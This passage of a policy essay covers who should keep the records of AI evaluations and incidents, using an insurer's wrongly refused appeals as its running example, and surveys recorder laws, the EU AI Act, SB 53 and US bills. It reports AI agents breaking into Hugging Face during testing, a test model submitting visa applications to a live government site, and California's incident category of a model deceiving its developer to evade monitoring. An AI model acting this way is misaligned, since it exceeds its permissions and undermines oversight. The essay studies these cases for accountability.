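Once the insurer knows the cause, it can search its production log for every appeal in which the date of the retrieved policy doesn't match the date of treatment. Suppose it finds 900 such appeals among 60,000, and the system had recommended refusal in 300 of them. Reviewers decide those 300 again and conclude that 110 customers should have been paid, only four of whom had complained. A search for similar complaints would have missed the other 106. Without a record of the retrieved documents, the insurer would have to work out which policy the system had used in each of the 60,000 appeals.

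The knee appeal should then become a permanent test item, stored with the correct outcome, the reason for it and the date of the incident. It needs two forms. To test the model, the harness gives it the saved 2025 policy, and the model should detect the mismatch and refer the file to an employee. To test the search tool, the system runs its live search, and it should find the 2026 policy and pay. A few variations with other treatments and dates would show whether the engineers had fixed the general fault or only this case.

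These items should stay separate from the original 400 appeals. If the insurer added 20 past failures to the suite and the repaired system passed them all, its score would rise from 368 out of 400 (92%) to 388 out of 420 (92.4%), even if it did no better on ordinary appeals. A separate set of known failures also has a stricter pass mark, since the system should get every item right. An insurer that owns the set can test the next provider's model on it before that model handles any real appeals.

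### Replaying an appeal after the model has gone

The replay depends on the provider still offering the old model version. Suppose the provider has retired that version, and the insurer sends the knee appeal to the replacement. The new model detects that the policy is outdated in all 50 attempts. That is good for future customers, but it isn't evidence of how the old model behaved. An investigator who treated the two models as interchangeable might decide that the outdated policy was harmless and blame the employee.

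An unannounced change to the software that serves the model causes the same problem, so Ezell and colleagues say a reconstruction may need the same runtime environment as well as the same model version.

Retirement policies give customers time to switch models before a shutdown, but no right to use the old model afterward. OpenAI can cut short its usual six months' notice for safety or compliance reasons, so a fault serious enough to need an investigation could also lead it to withdraw the model that investigators want to examine. After a shutdown, some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity through OpenAI's sales team, but OpenAI doesn't guarantee it. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This makes it technically possible to rerun tests on those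 models later, but doesn't give customers a right to have that done.

A model can be shut down well before a legal dispute about it ends. OpenAI scheduled the August 2025 version of GPT-5 to shut down on 11 December 2026, after 16 months, and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o had about 29 months. A lawsuit over a serious injury can easily take longer than either.

The cheapest precaution is to rerun the disputed appeals through the old model before the shutdown date. If the insurer has 300 of them and each call costs 50 cents, running each appeal 20 times costs $3,000. An investigator could use the saved outputs to see roughly how the model treated those appeals, but couldn't test it on new questions. An insurer that runs an open model on its own machines can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of the model and its software.

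For rented models, a contract could require the provider to keep each retired version offline for a fixed period and replay specific cases on request. Providers would object that old models take up expensive hardware and may have security flaws, but an occasional replay in a closed environment needs much less hardware and carries much less security risk than a public service. Ezell and colleagues similarly recommend programmes that give investigators secure access, either on the company's premises or through a special interface.

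### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The outside inquiry that followed is the best documented of those based on a provider's records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out its terms.

Three investigators, two from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research, spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They had agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, one of which OpenAI had proposed. Their scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. They could request data but couldn't retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't query the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and closed to its own researchers too. OpenAI had the right to redact non-public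 information from the report, though the investigators could state whether it had removed anything important. METR accepted free computing credits but no payment.

Some of the records proved unreliable.

These terms fell well short of what METR had called for in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted outside investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. It expected a full inquiry to take weeks or months. In the end, its team received about 1,300 transcripts, most of them so long that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. It spoke to nine OpenAI researchers but didn't get to run the main model, and the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope.

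OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting the team back twice, with more data, after the investigators pointed out gaps. The original plan was for two days. METR stood by its conclusions, but acknowledged that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had affected its judgement calls about drafting and redaction. An investigator who can work only by invitation will always face that pressure. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access, which should at least mean that outsiders already know the company's systems when something goes wrong.

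Unlike the insurer's case, the breach came out of an internal test, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as a research prototype that the company never intended to release. There was no deployer with its own logs, test suite and employees. The breach therefore isn't evidence of how a provider would respond to an insurer that asked about one wrongly refused appeal. The insurer would also have far less material to read.

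When AI agents attacked Hugging Face, what each company could investigate depended on the records it held. OpenAI's control of its data let it set the dates under examination and decide what the investigators could see. Hugging Face needed nobody's permission to analyse its own systems. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face published a technical account on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI did. Forlini found OpenAI's report notably less technical and noted that it left out the exact prompt given to the agents. But Hugging Face couldn't learn from its own logs why the agents had attacked it. Similarly, an insurer with good records could establish what its system did and whom it harmed, but would still need the provider to explain the model.

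### Crash recorders in cars

US law already gives car owners something like what the insurer would want from its contracts. Most new cars contain an event data recorder, which stores speed, braking and other measurements from the seconds around a crash. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, this data belongs to the car's owner, or to the lessee if the car is leased. Anyone else needs the owner's or lessee's consent or a court's authorisation to access it, except for federal safety investigations, emergency medical care and research that doesn't identify people.

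A separate federal rule requires manufacturers to ensure that a tool for reading the recorder is commercially available. Without it, the right of ownership would be much less useful, since a driver can't use a file that only the manufacturer can open. Likewise, owning evaluation records is much less useful if they are in a vendor's private format.

The Act covers only the recorder, while many modern cars also send video and driver-assistance data to the manufacturer. *Benavides v. Tesla*, which a federal jury in Miami decided in August 2025, shows why that gap matters. In 2019 a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on went through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. Within minutes the car had sent crash data to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. Tesla said for years that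 it couldn't find the data. An expert for the plaintiffs then recovered information from the car's computer showing the upload, and Tesla located the file on its servers. The company denied hiding it deliberately.

The jury found Tesla one-third responsible and the driver, who had been reaching for a dropped phone, two-thirds responsible. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The missing data clearly didn't help Tesla, though nobody can tell how much it affected the award. The trial came six years after the crash, and by then either of the OpenAI models above would have been gone for more than three years.

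The case also shows a weakness in giving records to an owner. Neither victim owned the Tesla, so the Act would not have given them the recorder's data without the owner's consent or a court's authorisation. A customer whose appeal fails would face the same obstacle if the records belonged to the insurer. If deployers own the records, affected people would therefore need a right to see the records of their own cases.

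### Flight recorders

After an aviation accident, an airline still owns its flight records but no longer controls them. Normally, the airline controls the flight recorders on its aircraft and can use the data to improve its operations. After an accident in the United States, it must preserve the recorders until the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, takes custody of them. The NTSB reads the data itself. It usually invites the airline and the manufacturer to contribute technical knowledge, but it excludes their lawyers and insurers and writes its own conclusions about the cause.

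US law also limits what others may do with the material. The NTSB can't release cockpit voice recordings to the public, though it publishes the relevant parts of transcripts. People suing for damages can't use its conclusions about cause as evidence, but they can use its factual reports. These rules encourage pilots and companies to cooperate while leaving the basic facts available to victims.

Even good rules about who holds the records don't help if the records have been erased. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours, and nobody switched it off in time, so it recorded over the emergency. Congress responded that year by requiring recorders that hold 25 hours. A log of insurance appeals that is kept for only 30 days has the same defect when customers have four months to complain.

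AI has no counterpart to the NTSB. One refused knee operation wouldn't justify creating one, but 110 wrongful refusals from a single fault might justify an outside investigator with the power to take a sealed copy of the log. This would be easier than in aviation because the records are digital, so the insurer can hand over a full copy and keep working with the original.

### GovAI's proposals

The Hugging Face breach prompted proposals to make such investigations less dependent on goodwill. In September 2026, the research organisation GovAI published a policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, with seven recommendations for developers of the most advanced models. Most have a sensible equivalent for the insurer.

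| GovAI's recommendation | A possible equivalent for the insurer |
|---|---|
| Make developers report near misses | Record bad recommendations that an employee caught |
| Include incidents in training, testing and internal use | Include failures in trials before launch |
| Require independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses | Hire an outsider when one fault affects many customers |
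| Make it easier to trace an action to the agent responsible | Log which system version and which employee handled each appeal |
| Specify the data that developers must preserve | Keep the records listed above for a fixed period |
| Pilot safe harbours for early and candid reports | Treat an insurer more leniently if it reports a fault and repays customers promptly |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out and share the lessons | Add permanent test items and share anonymised versions with other insurers |

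Data preservation comes first in practice, because even an investigator with full legal powers can't recover a deleted log. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that US state laws require developers to report certain incidents but don't specify what evidence they must keep or what investigation should follow. GovAI adds that the EU, which OpenAI notified of the breach, doesn't require an independent investigation either.

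Testing incidents belong on the list too. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live US government website (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Nobody processed them, so a rule covering only actual harm might have missed the episode.

Near misses may be the most useful records for a deployer. They are far more common than complaints, and an employee who catches an error usually knows what was wrong with it. Near misses also carry less legal risk because the customer received the right decision. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026) examines near-miss reporting, among other practices, in nine case studies from safety-critical industries.

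Independent investigation is harder to scale. An insurer that handles 100,000 appeals a year and gets 8% of them wrong makes 8,000 errors, too many for an outside body to examine individually. It would be more practical to investigate only when the same cause has affected a certain number of customers, but nobody would know how many were affected until the insurer had done its own search. GovAI's recommendations on data and investigations would apply to developers, so they wouldn't oblige an insurer to keep any data.

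### Would deployers keep fewer records?

The main objection to relying on deployers is that their records can be used against them. If three of the 400 test appeals involved a change of policy and the system failed two of them before launch, a customer's lawyer could argue that the insurer knew about the fault. The insurer's lawyer might well advise it to run fewer tests, save only the totals or delete the logs after a month.

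US law only partly prevents this. A company must preserve relevant records once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. If it then carelessly loses electronic records that nobody can replace, a judge can order measures to remedy the harm to the other side. The company must have meant to deprive its opponent of the records before the judge can tell a jury to assume they were unfavourable. Before a dispute is foreseeable, routine deletion is usually lawful unless a specific rule forbids it. In 2005 the Supreme Court overturned Arthur Andersen's conviction over the destruction of Enron documents, and observed that companies commonly have retention policies designed partly to keep information from others. Insurers must generally keep claim files for years, but such rules may not cover test results or documents an AI system retrieved.

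There are no good figures on how often deployers delete AI records for this reason, but they do have an incentive to. Providers fear lawsuits too, and the plaintiffs in *Benavides* had such trouble partly because Tesla held the only complete copy. Each company's incentive to keep the evidence depends on who caused the failure. If the model was at fault, the insurer has a strong reason to keep it, since it may want the provider to pay, but if the insurer's own document store was at fault, the provider has more reason to. Neither company is therefore a reliable sole holder, and the safest arrangement is for each to keep a copy of what passed between them.

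If the insurer deletes its records, it also loses its best defence in the cases it decided correctly, and after the knee appeal it would have no way to find the other 109 customers. A company that faces many small claims may still prefer not to know about its errors, because customers who never learn of an error don't sue.

Under the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, the analysis that a hospital prepares for a recognised patient safety organisation is generally confidential and inadmissible in court, but the patient's original medical record is not. The same compromise would suit AI incidents. The insurer's staff could discuss frankly why the system failed, while the input, retrieved policy, output, employee's actions and test scores stayed available to a court. The law would have to list those records as unprotected, or companies would label everything as analysis.

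The insurer and its provider can also agree in their contract, before anything goes wrong, to keep records at least until the deadlines for customers to complain and sue have passed. Neither could then shorten that period alone after a complaint, and tamper-evident records would reveal an attempt to alter them.

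## What would it change for regulators?

Unlike an auditor hired by an insurer, a regulator can order the insurer to answer questions. That power is of little use if nobody ran the tests or kept the logs. If deployers held their own evaluation suites and records, regulators could learn more with the powers they already have. Most new AI laws do little to bring this about, because they regulate developers rather than deployers.

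### Four ways to use an evaluation

| Use | Example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Demand existing records | The regulator asks for every test run of the past two years | The insurer kept item-level results and can still read them |
| Order new tests | It orders a test on appeals where the policy recently changed | The insurer has a working harness and the right to test |
| Run the deployer's suite itself | Its own engineers run the 400 appeals | An open format, and access to the insurer's system |
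| Compare many deployers | It looks for insurers with unusually many wrongful refusals | Some identical test items, marked in the same way |

Deployer-held, portable suites help most with the first three. US state insurance departments, for example, supervise insurers, not AI companies. If an insurer has its own copy of the records, the department can get them with one letter to the insurer, but if they exist only on a vendor's platform, it may need help from a company outside its authority, perhaps in another country.

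After the knee case, a department might order every insurer with a similar system to test it on 50 appeals in which the policy had just changed. An insurer with a working suite could reply within days, but the others would first have to build one.

The department can check the insurer's work by running the suite itself. Suppose the insurer reports 368 passes out of 400, and the department's engineers get 336 with the same items and the same version of the system. Chance does not plausibly explain a gap this large (z ≈ 3.5), so either the two set-ups differ or the insurer's report is wrong. The department could then add items the insurer has never seen.

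Portability helps regulators least when they compare insurers. Insurer A may score 92% on its own appeals and insurer B only 88% because B's appeals are harder. To correct for this, the department could give every insurer the same 100 anonymised appeals in addition to its own suite. For an insurer with a true pass rate of 90%, the 95% margin on 100 items is about six points either way. The department could therefore spot an insurer that scored 70%, but it couldn't rank those between 86% and 94%. Among 50 equally good insurers, two or three would fall outside the margin by chance, so a low score should lead to a closer look before any penalty.

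Bank regulators have run a comparison of this kind, and it revealed differences that nobody could have found in one bank's records. In 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards, had 32 large banks use their own models to estimate the risk of the same borrowers. For a bank with a capital ratio (its financial cushion relative to its risks) of 10%, the differences between models could move the ratio by as much as two percentage points in either direction, though the differences were smaller for most banks.

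### Which version of the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act gives regulators some of these powers, but its main duties for deployers do not apply yet. The EU has amended the Act through a "digital omnibus", a law that changes several rules at once. This law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Anyone looking up a duty now has to read the 2024 Act together with these amendments.

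The Act's strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems. According to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, these rules will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to systems listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the start date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the omnibus also expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, and extended the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. The extended legal basis may help deployers compare how a system treats different groups.

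Many systems will be exempt from the high-risk rules even after 2027. Those already in use on the starting date generally stay exempt until their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. Old test records would help a regulator decide whether a system had changed enough to lose its exemption.

The insurer's appeals system might not be high-risk, because Annex III doesn't mention appeals to a private insurer. It does include AI that sets prices or assesses risk for life and health insurance, and AI that decides who gets public benefits, including healthcare. Suppose the insurer has a European branch that decides appeals for a public health scheme. The system would then probably be high-risk.

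### Who has to do what under the Act

| Who | Article | Duty or power |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | 12 | Build the system so that it records events automatically |
| Provider | 19 | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Provider | 72 | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life |
| Provider | 73 | Report serious incidents, normally within 15 days |
| Deployer | 26 | Monitor the system, report risks and serious incidents, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
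| National authority | 74 | Obtain the provider's documentation and its training, validation and test data; obtain source code as a last resort |
| AI Office | 92 | Evaluate general-purpose AI models, itself or through independent experts |

Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but for most systems it doesn't list what the logs must contain. An insurer could keep the required logs and still lack the text of the policy its system retrieved, which was the decisive record in the knee case. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short. If the system rejected an appeal in March, the branch could delete the log in September unless another law required it to keep the log longer.

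Under Article 26, a deployer monitors the system by following the provider's instructions for use. If the deployer suspects a serious risk, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the national authority. After a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, and then the authority. The provider's monitoring under Article 72 may draw on data from deployers, so a deployer with good records could help improve the product for other users.

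A serious incident is one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider has ten days to report a death and two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure. It must also investigate, and until it has informed the authority, it may not change the system in a way that could obscure the cause. A late payment for a knee operation would probably not count as a serious incident, but a pattern of refusals that unlawfully disadvantaged one ethnic group probably would. The branch could discover such a pattern only by testing for it.

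Article 74 lets authorities examine a provider's data sets, remotely if necessary. They can also demand source code if they need it to judge whether the system complies and other tests and documents have proved insufficient. Under Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask the authority to organise a test of a high-risk system when the documents aren't enough to establish whether someone has broken the law.

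The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began on 2 August 2026. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model when the provider's documents leave doubt about compliance, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU. It can request API access and source code. Like any test of a model alone, such an evaluation wouldn't cover the branch's own system.

### The missing duty to keep tests

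The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to document its testing procedures, data and measures, along with the test logs and signed reports, and to keep these documents for ten years. Article 26 contains no similar duty for deployers. The branch would have to keep six months of logs from real use, but it wouldn't have to own a test suite, run one or save the results.

An authority could probably still demand any tests the branch had chosen to run, because the Act's general market-surveillance powers also cover deployers. This gives branches an incentive to test less, since more testing leaves them with more to hand over.

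A deployer that builds its own system around a rented model may also count as the system's provider, and would then have both sets of duties. If the branch assembled its appeals system itself, it would have to test the system and keep the evidence for ten years, whereas if it bought the same system ready-made, the vendor would hold that evidence and the branch would need none of its own. The risk to customers is the same in both cases, and the vendor has probably never tested the system on the branch's policies.

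The simplest remedy would be a short addition to Article 26. It could require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the results of any test they rely on when they approve or change a system, for as long as they use the system and for a few years afterwards. That would add little work for deployers that already test, but it wouldn't make other deployers start testing.

### What California counts as an incident

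US law on advanced AI is also mostly about developers. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has required developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. Four kinds of event count:

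- someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and a death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and a death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

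A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with certain weapons, carries out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

This is a high threshold. The July break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so an incident like it would probably count only if it met the test for deception. The insurer's 110 wrongful refusals fall far below the threshold. Members of the public, and presumably deployers, can use the state's reporting system, but the law doesn't require deployers to report anything. New York and Illinois have since passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with California's.

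### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

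| Bill | Who would evaluate models | What stands out |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Government safety standards, and liability for unintended actions that harm third parties |

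Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act offers the clearest description of an evaluator's access. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026) covers the July version, which Trahan has since revised. That version would require developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years to hire a licensed evaluator, who could see unredacted records at any time. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then restrict the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for 90 days on a final one.

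The July version also had a lower reporting threshold than California's. Theft of a model's weights or a loss of control would have counted even if nobody was hurt. That version would have barred states from adding some kinds of duties for developers but left them free to regulate deployers, so state insurance departments could have kept setting rules for the appeals system. The revised bill has dropped the restriction on states.

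Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues write that the act's requirement for approval before release would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law. They also report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

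The SAFE AI Act draft would give the government the closest view of AI models, because government evaluators would test them before a company used them internally as well as before release. The sponsors' earlier outline (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) also includes incident reporting and civil penalties. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. A bill signed in January 2027 would have little effect on routine testing until the middle of 2028.

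These bills would affect the insurer mainly through its supplier. Evaluators might stop a dangerous model before the insurer could rent it, and reports might help the insurer choose between models. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act could also make deployers' records more valuable. If a developer had to pay for harm from a model's unintended actions, the developer would want to know whether the model or the insurer's outdated documents had caused the harm, and the insurer would need its own evidence to show which.

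Deployers' suites could help these new regulators in return. Before approving a model, the Commerce Department could ask a few dozen volunteers, such as hospitals, banks and insurers, to run their own suites on it. Each would report how many of its test items changed from pass to fail, without revealing the items. The results wouldn't be comparable between volunteers, but a sudden decline at many of them would warn of problems that tests for catastrophic risks could miss. None of the three bills appears to require anything like this.

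### How banks check the models they buy

Outside AI law, some industries have long expected users to test the models they buy. Banks have used statistical models for decades to decide on loans and measure their own risks. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another US bank regulator issued guidance on these models, usually called SR 11-7, which became the standard reference.

SR 11-7 asked banks to validate models before use and to keep checking them afterwards. It called for reviewers who neither built the model nor depended on it, and who had enough knowledge and authority to challenge it. Validation had three parts: checking that the design made sense, monitoring whether the model still worked as intended, and comparing its predictions with what later happened.

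Under the guidance, bought models had to meet the same principles. Because a vendor may hide its code, a bank might have to rely more on testing how the outputs respond to different inputs. The bank should ask for the vendor's test results but also compare the model's predictions with its own customers' outcomes. It should know enough to carry on if the vendor stopped supporting the model. Apart from the format of the records, this fifteen-year-old guidance is close to the case for deployer-held suites.

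The regulators replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026. The new guidance is less prescriptive and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. A bank that used a language model to sort complaints would still have to manage the risks of its supplier under other rules, but the main guidance on model testing would no longer apply to that model. The exclusion is understandable, since it is hard to test a drafted letter by comparing predictions with outcomes, but it leaves banks with the least specific guidance for the models that are hardest to predict.

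Nobody has a good count of the failures that bank validation has prevented, but a required review can miss a simple mistake. In January 2012 JPMorgan Chase adopted a new model for measuring the risk of a London trading unit. One of its spreadsheets divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. This halved the result and made the trades look less risky than they were. The bank's model reviewers had approved the model. The unit lost more than $6 billion that year.

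JPMorgan had a review team, written procedures and regulators on its premises, but nobody recalculated even a few of the model's results by hand. A regulator that received the test items as well as the approval could have done this itself, though only if it had thought to check this model among the hundreds a large bank uses.

### What hospitals and health insurers have to check

US rules for hospitals are patchier. Makers of AI that counts as a medical device have to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it, but much hospital software, including many prediction tools, never goes through that process. Since May 2025, a federal anti-discrimination rule has required hospitals and many health insurers to make reasonable efforts to identify patient-care tools that rely on characteristics such as race or sex, and to reduce the risk of discrimination, but it doesn't prescribe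 a test.

More detailed advice is voluntary. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance asking hospitals to check AI tools locally, monitor them after launch and share safety events anonymously. Nong and colleagues found that most hospitals with predictive models were already checking accuracy on their own data in 2023.

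Hospitals must report harm from medical devices. When a device may have caused a death, the hospital has ten working days to tell the FDA and the manufacturer. For a serious injury, it normally tells the manufacturer. This is one of the few rules that make a deployer report on a product it bought, but hospitals have followed it unevenly. The FDA inspected 17 hospitals from late 2015 and found that some had not sent required reports or lacked proper reporting procedures. Staff may not realise that a device contributed to an injury, and this is likely to be a worse problem with software whose mistakes resemble ordinary errors of judgement.

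Health insurers face some of the most direct requirements. Since January 2025, a California law has required them to periodically review the performance of any AI tool they use to decide whether treatment is medically necessary, and to let the state inspect it. Only a qualified clinician may refuse treatment on medical grounds. The law doesn't specify what a review must include, so an insurer could test the tool again on 400 appeals with agreed outcomes or just hold a meeting about it.

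Many states have also adopted the NAIC's 2023 model bulletin. It says examiners may ask insurers for records of how they tested their AI systems, including those they bought, and it encourages contracts that give insurers audit rights and require vendors to cooperate with regulators. The bulletin relies almost entirely on the power to demand existing records. An insurer whose vendor holds all the test records could find it hard to comply, so it has a commercial reason to insist on an export clause.

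### Does existing US law already support evaluation?

Ho and colleagues argue that US public law already gives regulators of AI much of the authority they need. They point to three bodies of law that apply to federal agencies.

The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires agencies to set goals, measure progress and explain shortfalls. The Evidence Act of 2018 makes them list the main questions about their programmes and plan studies to answer them. Procurement rules let agencies demand prototypes, pilot tests and proof of quality from suppliers. White House memoranda add duties for "high-impact" AI, such as testing it in realistic conditions before launch and monitoring it afterwards. However, a later administration can withdraw a memorandum much more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

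Ho and colleagues propose a system with three levels. Agencies would report basic performance measures for every AI project. They would require continuing quality checks on the systems they buy, and vendors would bear the burden of proof. They would also run randomised trials of the most important systems, using the AI in some cases and not in others.

The third level can show whether customers are better off with the insurer's system than without it. No test suite can show this, even if it shows that the system gets 92% of appeals right. In a trial with Colorado's labour department, reviewers of benefit claims liked an AI tool that helped them establish the facts, and results looked better than in earlier years. The randomised comparison found no saving in time, but it suggested that the tool might make reviewers more consistent, which a survey of satisfied users would not have revealed.

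Agencies do far less evaluation than the law authorizes. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security listed 26 AI applications that could affect people's rights, such as facial recognition and traveller screening, but its 2025 evaluation plan mentions none of them. The Treasury has over 100,000 staff and fewer than five full-time evaluators. The government has also closed the Office of Evaluation Sciences, which had completed more than 120 evaluations for agencies since 2015. Ho and colleagues conclude that the main obstacles are limited independence and money, and that legal authority is less of a problem.

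The argument is convincing for agencies that deploy AI themselves. It is much less convincing for oversight of private companies, because none of these laws lets an insurance department order an insurer to run a trial. Ho and colleagues also intend their proposals as a model for the private sector, and some would transfer easily. For instance, they want Congress or the White House to declare "no testing" clauses unenforceable in government contracts for AI that affects rights or safety. State legislatures could do the same for contracts with insurers and hospitals.

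They also want to clarify who may see test results. Current guidance bars contract terms that stop an agency from disclosing a vendor's tests "internally". A narrow reading of that word could exclude an outside evaluator the agency has hired, so they would interpret it to include one. A private deployer should avoid the same ambiguity by naming its auditors and regulators in the contract.

### Burdens on small deployers

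Requiring organisations to keep a suite would cost small ones much more per decision. If two reviewers each spend 20 minutes on each of 400 appeals, at $60 an hour, establishing the agreed outcomes would cost about $16,000. In the first year, an insurer that decides 100,000 appeals would pay 16 cents per appeal, and one that decides 2,000 would pay $8. A clinic might respond by giving up a useful tool, or by buying a ready-made suite that satisfies the rule but tests very little.

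Regulators can reduce the burden by scaling it to the harm a system could do. A small insurer could keep its logs and run 50 shared appeals a year, while a large one maintains a full suite. The vendor could supply the harness and pay for the runs. But size alone is a poor guide, since a small hospital can use a very dangerous tool.

A rule could also produce results that nobody can compare. If every insurer chose its own items, graders and pass mark, a regulator with 200 reports would know little about which insurers to visit. A uniform test would make the results comparable but miss each insurer's particular policies, and insurers would soon tune their systems to it. The best approach seems to be a private suite plus a small common set that changes every year.

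### Less candid testing

The most serious drawback is that deployers may stop looking for faults if a regulator can demand every result. Fear of lawsuits already discourages them from looking, and a regulator can also fine them or withdraw permission to use the system.

Federal agencies have shown how organisations behave when they choose the measures others judge them by. After Congress linked performance figures to budgets, agencies learned to choose goals they could reliably meet, as Ho and colleagues recount. The Social Security Administration aimed to process initial disability claims in 164 days on average in 2023, took 218, and set its 2025 goal at 215. US Customs and Border Protection reported that its system for identifying suspicious travellers and cargo was above target on every measure. The measures included uptime and the value of drugs seized, but not accuracy or false alarms.

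An insurer could do the same by testing only easy appeals and reporting 99%. A regulator that received the item-level results could see how easy the appeals were, which is a good reason to ask for more than scores. It could also take a random sample from the production log. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Ho and colleagues cite, supports this kind of check. When the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors reported more truthfully and factories polluted less.

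Another remedy is to protect some tests from disclosure, as US lending law does. A lender may test itself for discrimination, for example by sending in people who pose as applicants, and keep the results from regulators and plaintiffs if it corrects any likely violation. The protection doesn't cover ordinary loan files or studies of them.

The same division would suit AI. The insurer could send its system invented appeals that differ only in the customer's apparent ethnicity, and keep the results private as long as it fixed what it found and repaid anyone affected. A regulator could still demand the production logs and the tests the insurer relied on when it launched the system. The insurer might label every embarrassing test exploratory after the fact, so it should have to register each protected test before running it.

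## Can a deployer's tests be trusted, and who else could hold them?

An insurer that holds its own tests benefits from a good result, which reassures its regulator and its largest customers and lets it keep a system that saves money. Outside testers that sell evaluations have conflicts of interest too, but they risk their reputation with other clients if they distort a result. An insurer with a private test suite risks less, because nobody else may ever see how it chose the appeals used in the tests.

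The insurer can inflate its score without falsifying anything. Besides choosing easy appeals, it can test repeatedly and leave out the bad runs. If the system gets 90% of appeals right and the insurer tests it on ten separate samples of 400 appeals, the best of the ten scores will be about 92.3% on average. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar case, in which a leading AI developer tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, and then published the top scorer.

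An honest insurer's tests can also be wrong. Its own reviewers supply the agreed outcomes, so if they habitually refuse a treatment that the policy covers, the suite will mark refusals as correct and fail a system that rightly approves the treatment. Small deployers may have nobody who can tell whether the answer or the grader is at fault. Even careful insurers end up with scores that outsiders can't compare.

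As with hired testers, the danger is greatest when the insurer wants a result to show to someone else.

### How a self-interested deployer would respond to an audit

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, works out what a deployer would do if it could describe the conditions of its own test. In this model, a deployer claims that one exact configuration of its system fails less than a set share of the time, on a declared mix of cases, until an expiry date. An auditor then tests the system on cases drawn from the declared mix. With 400 cases, a 5% limit on failures and a 2.5% risk of passing a system right at the limit, the system passes if it fails no more than 11 cases.

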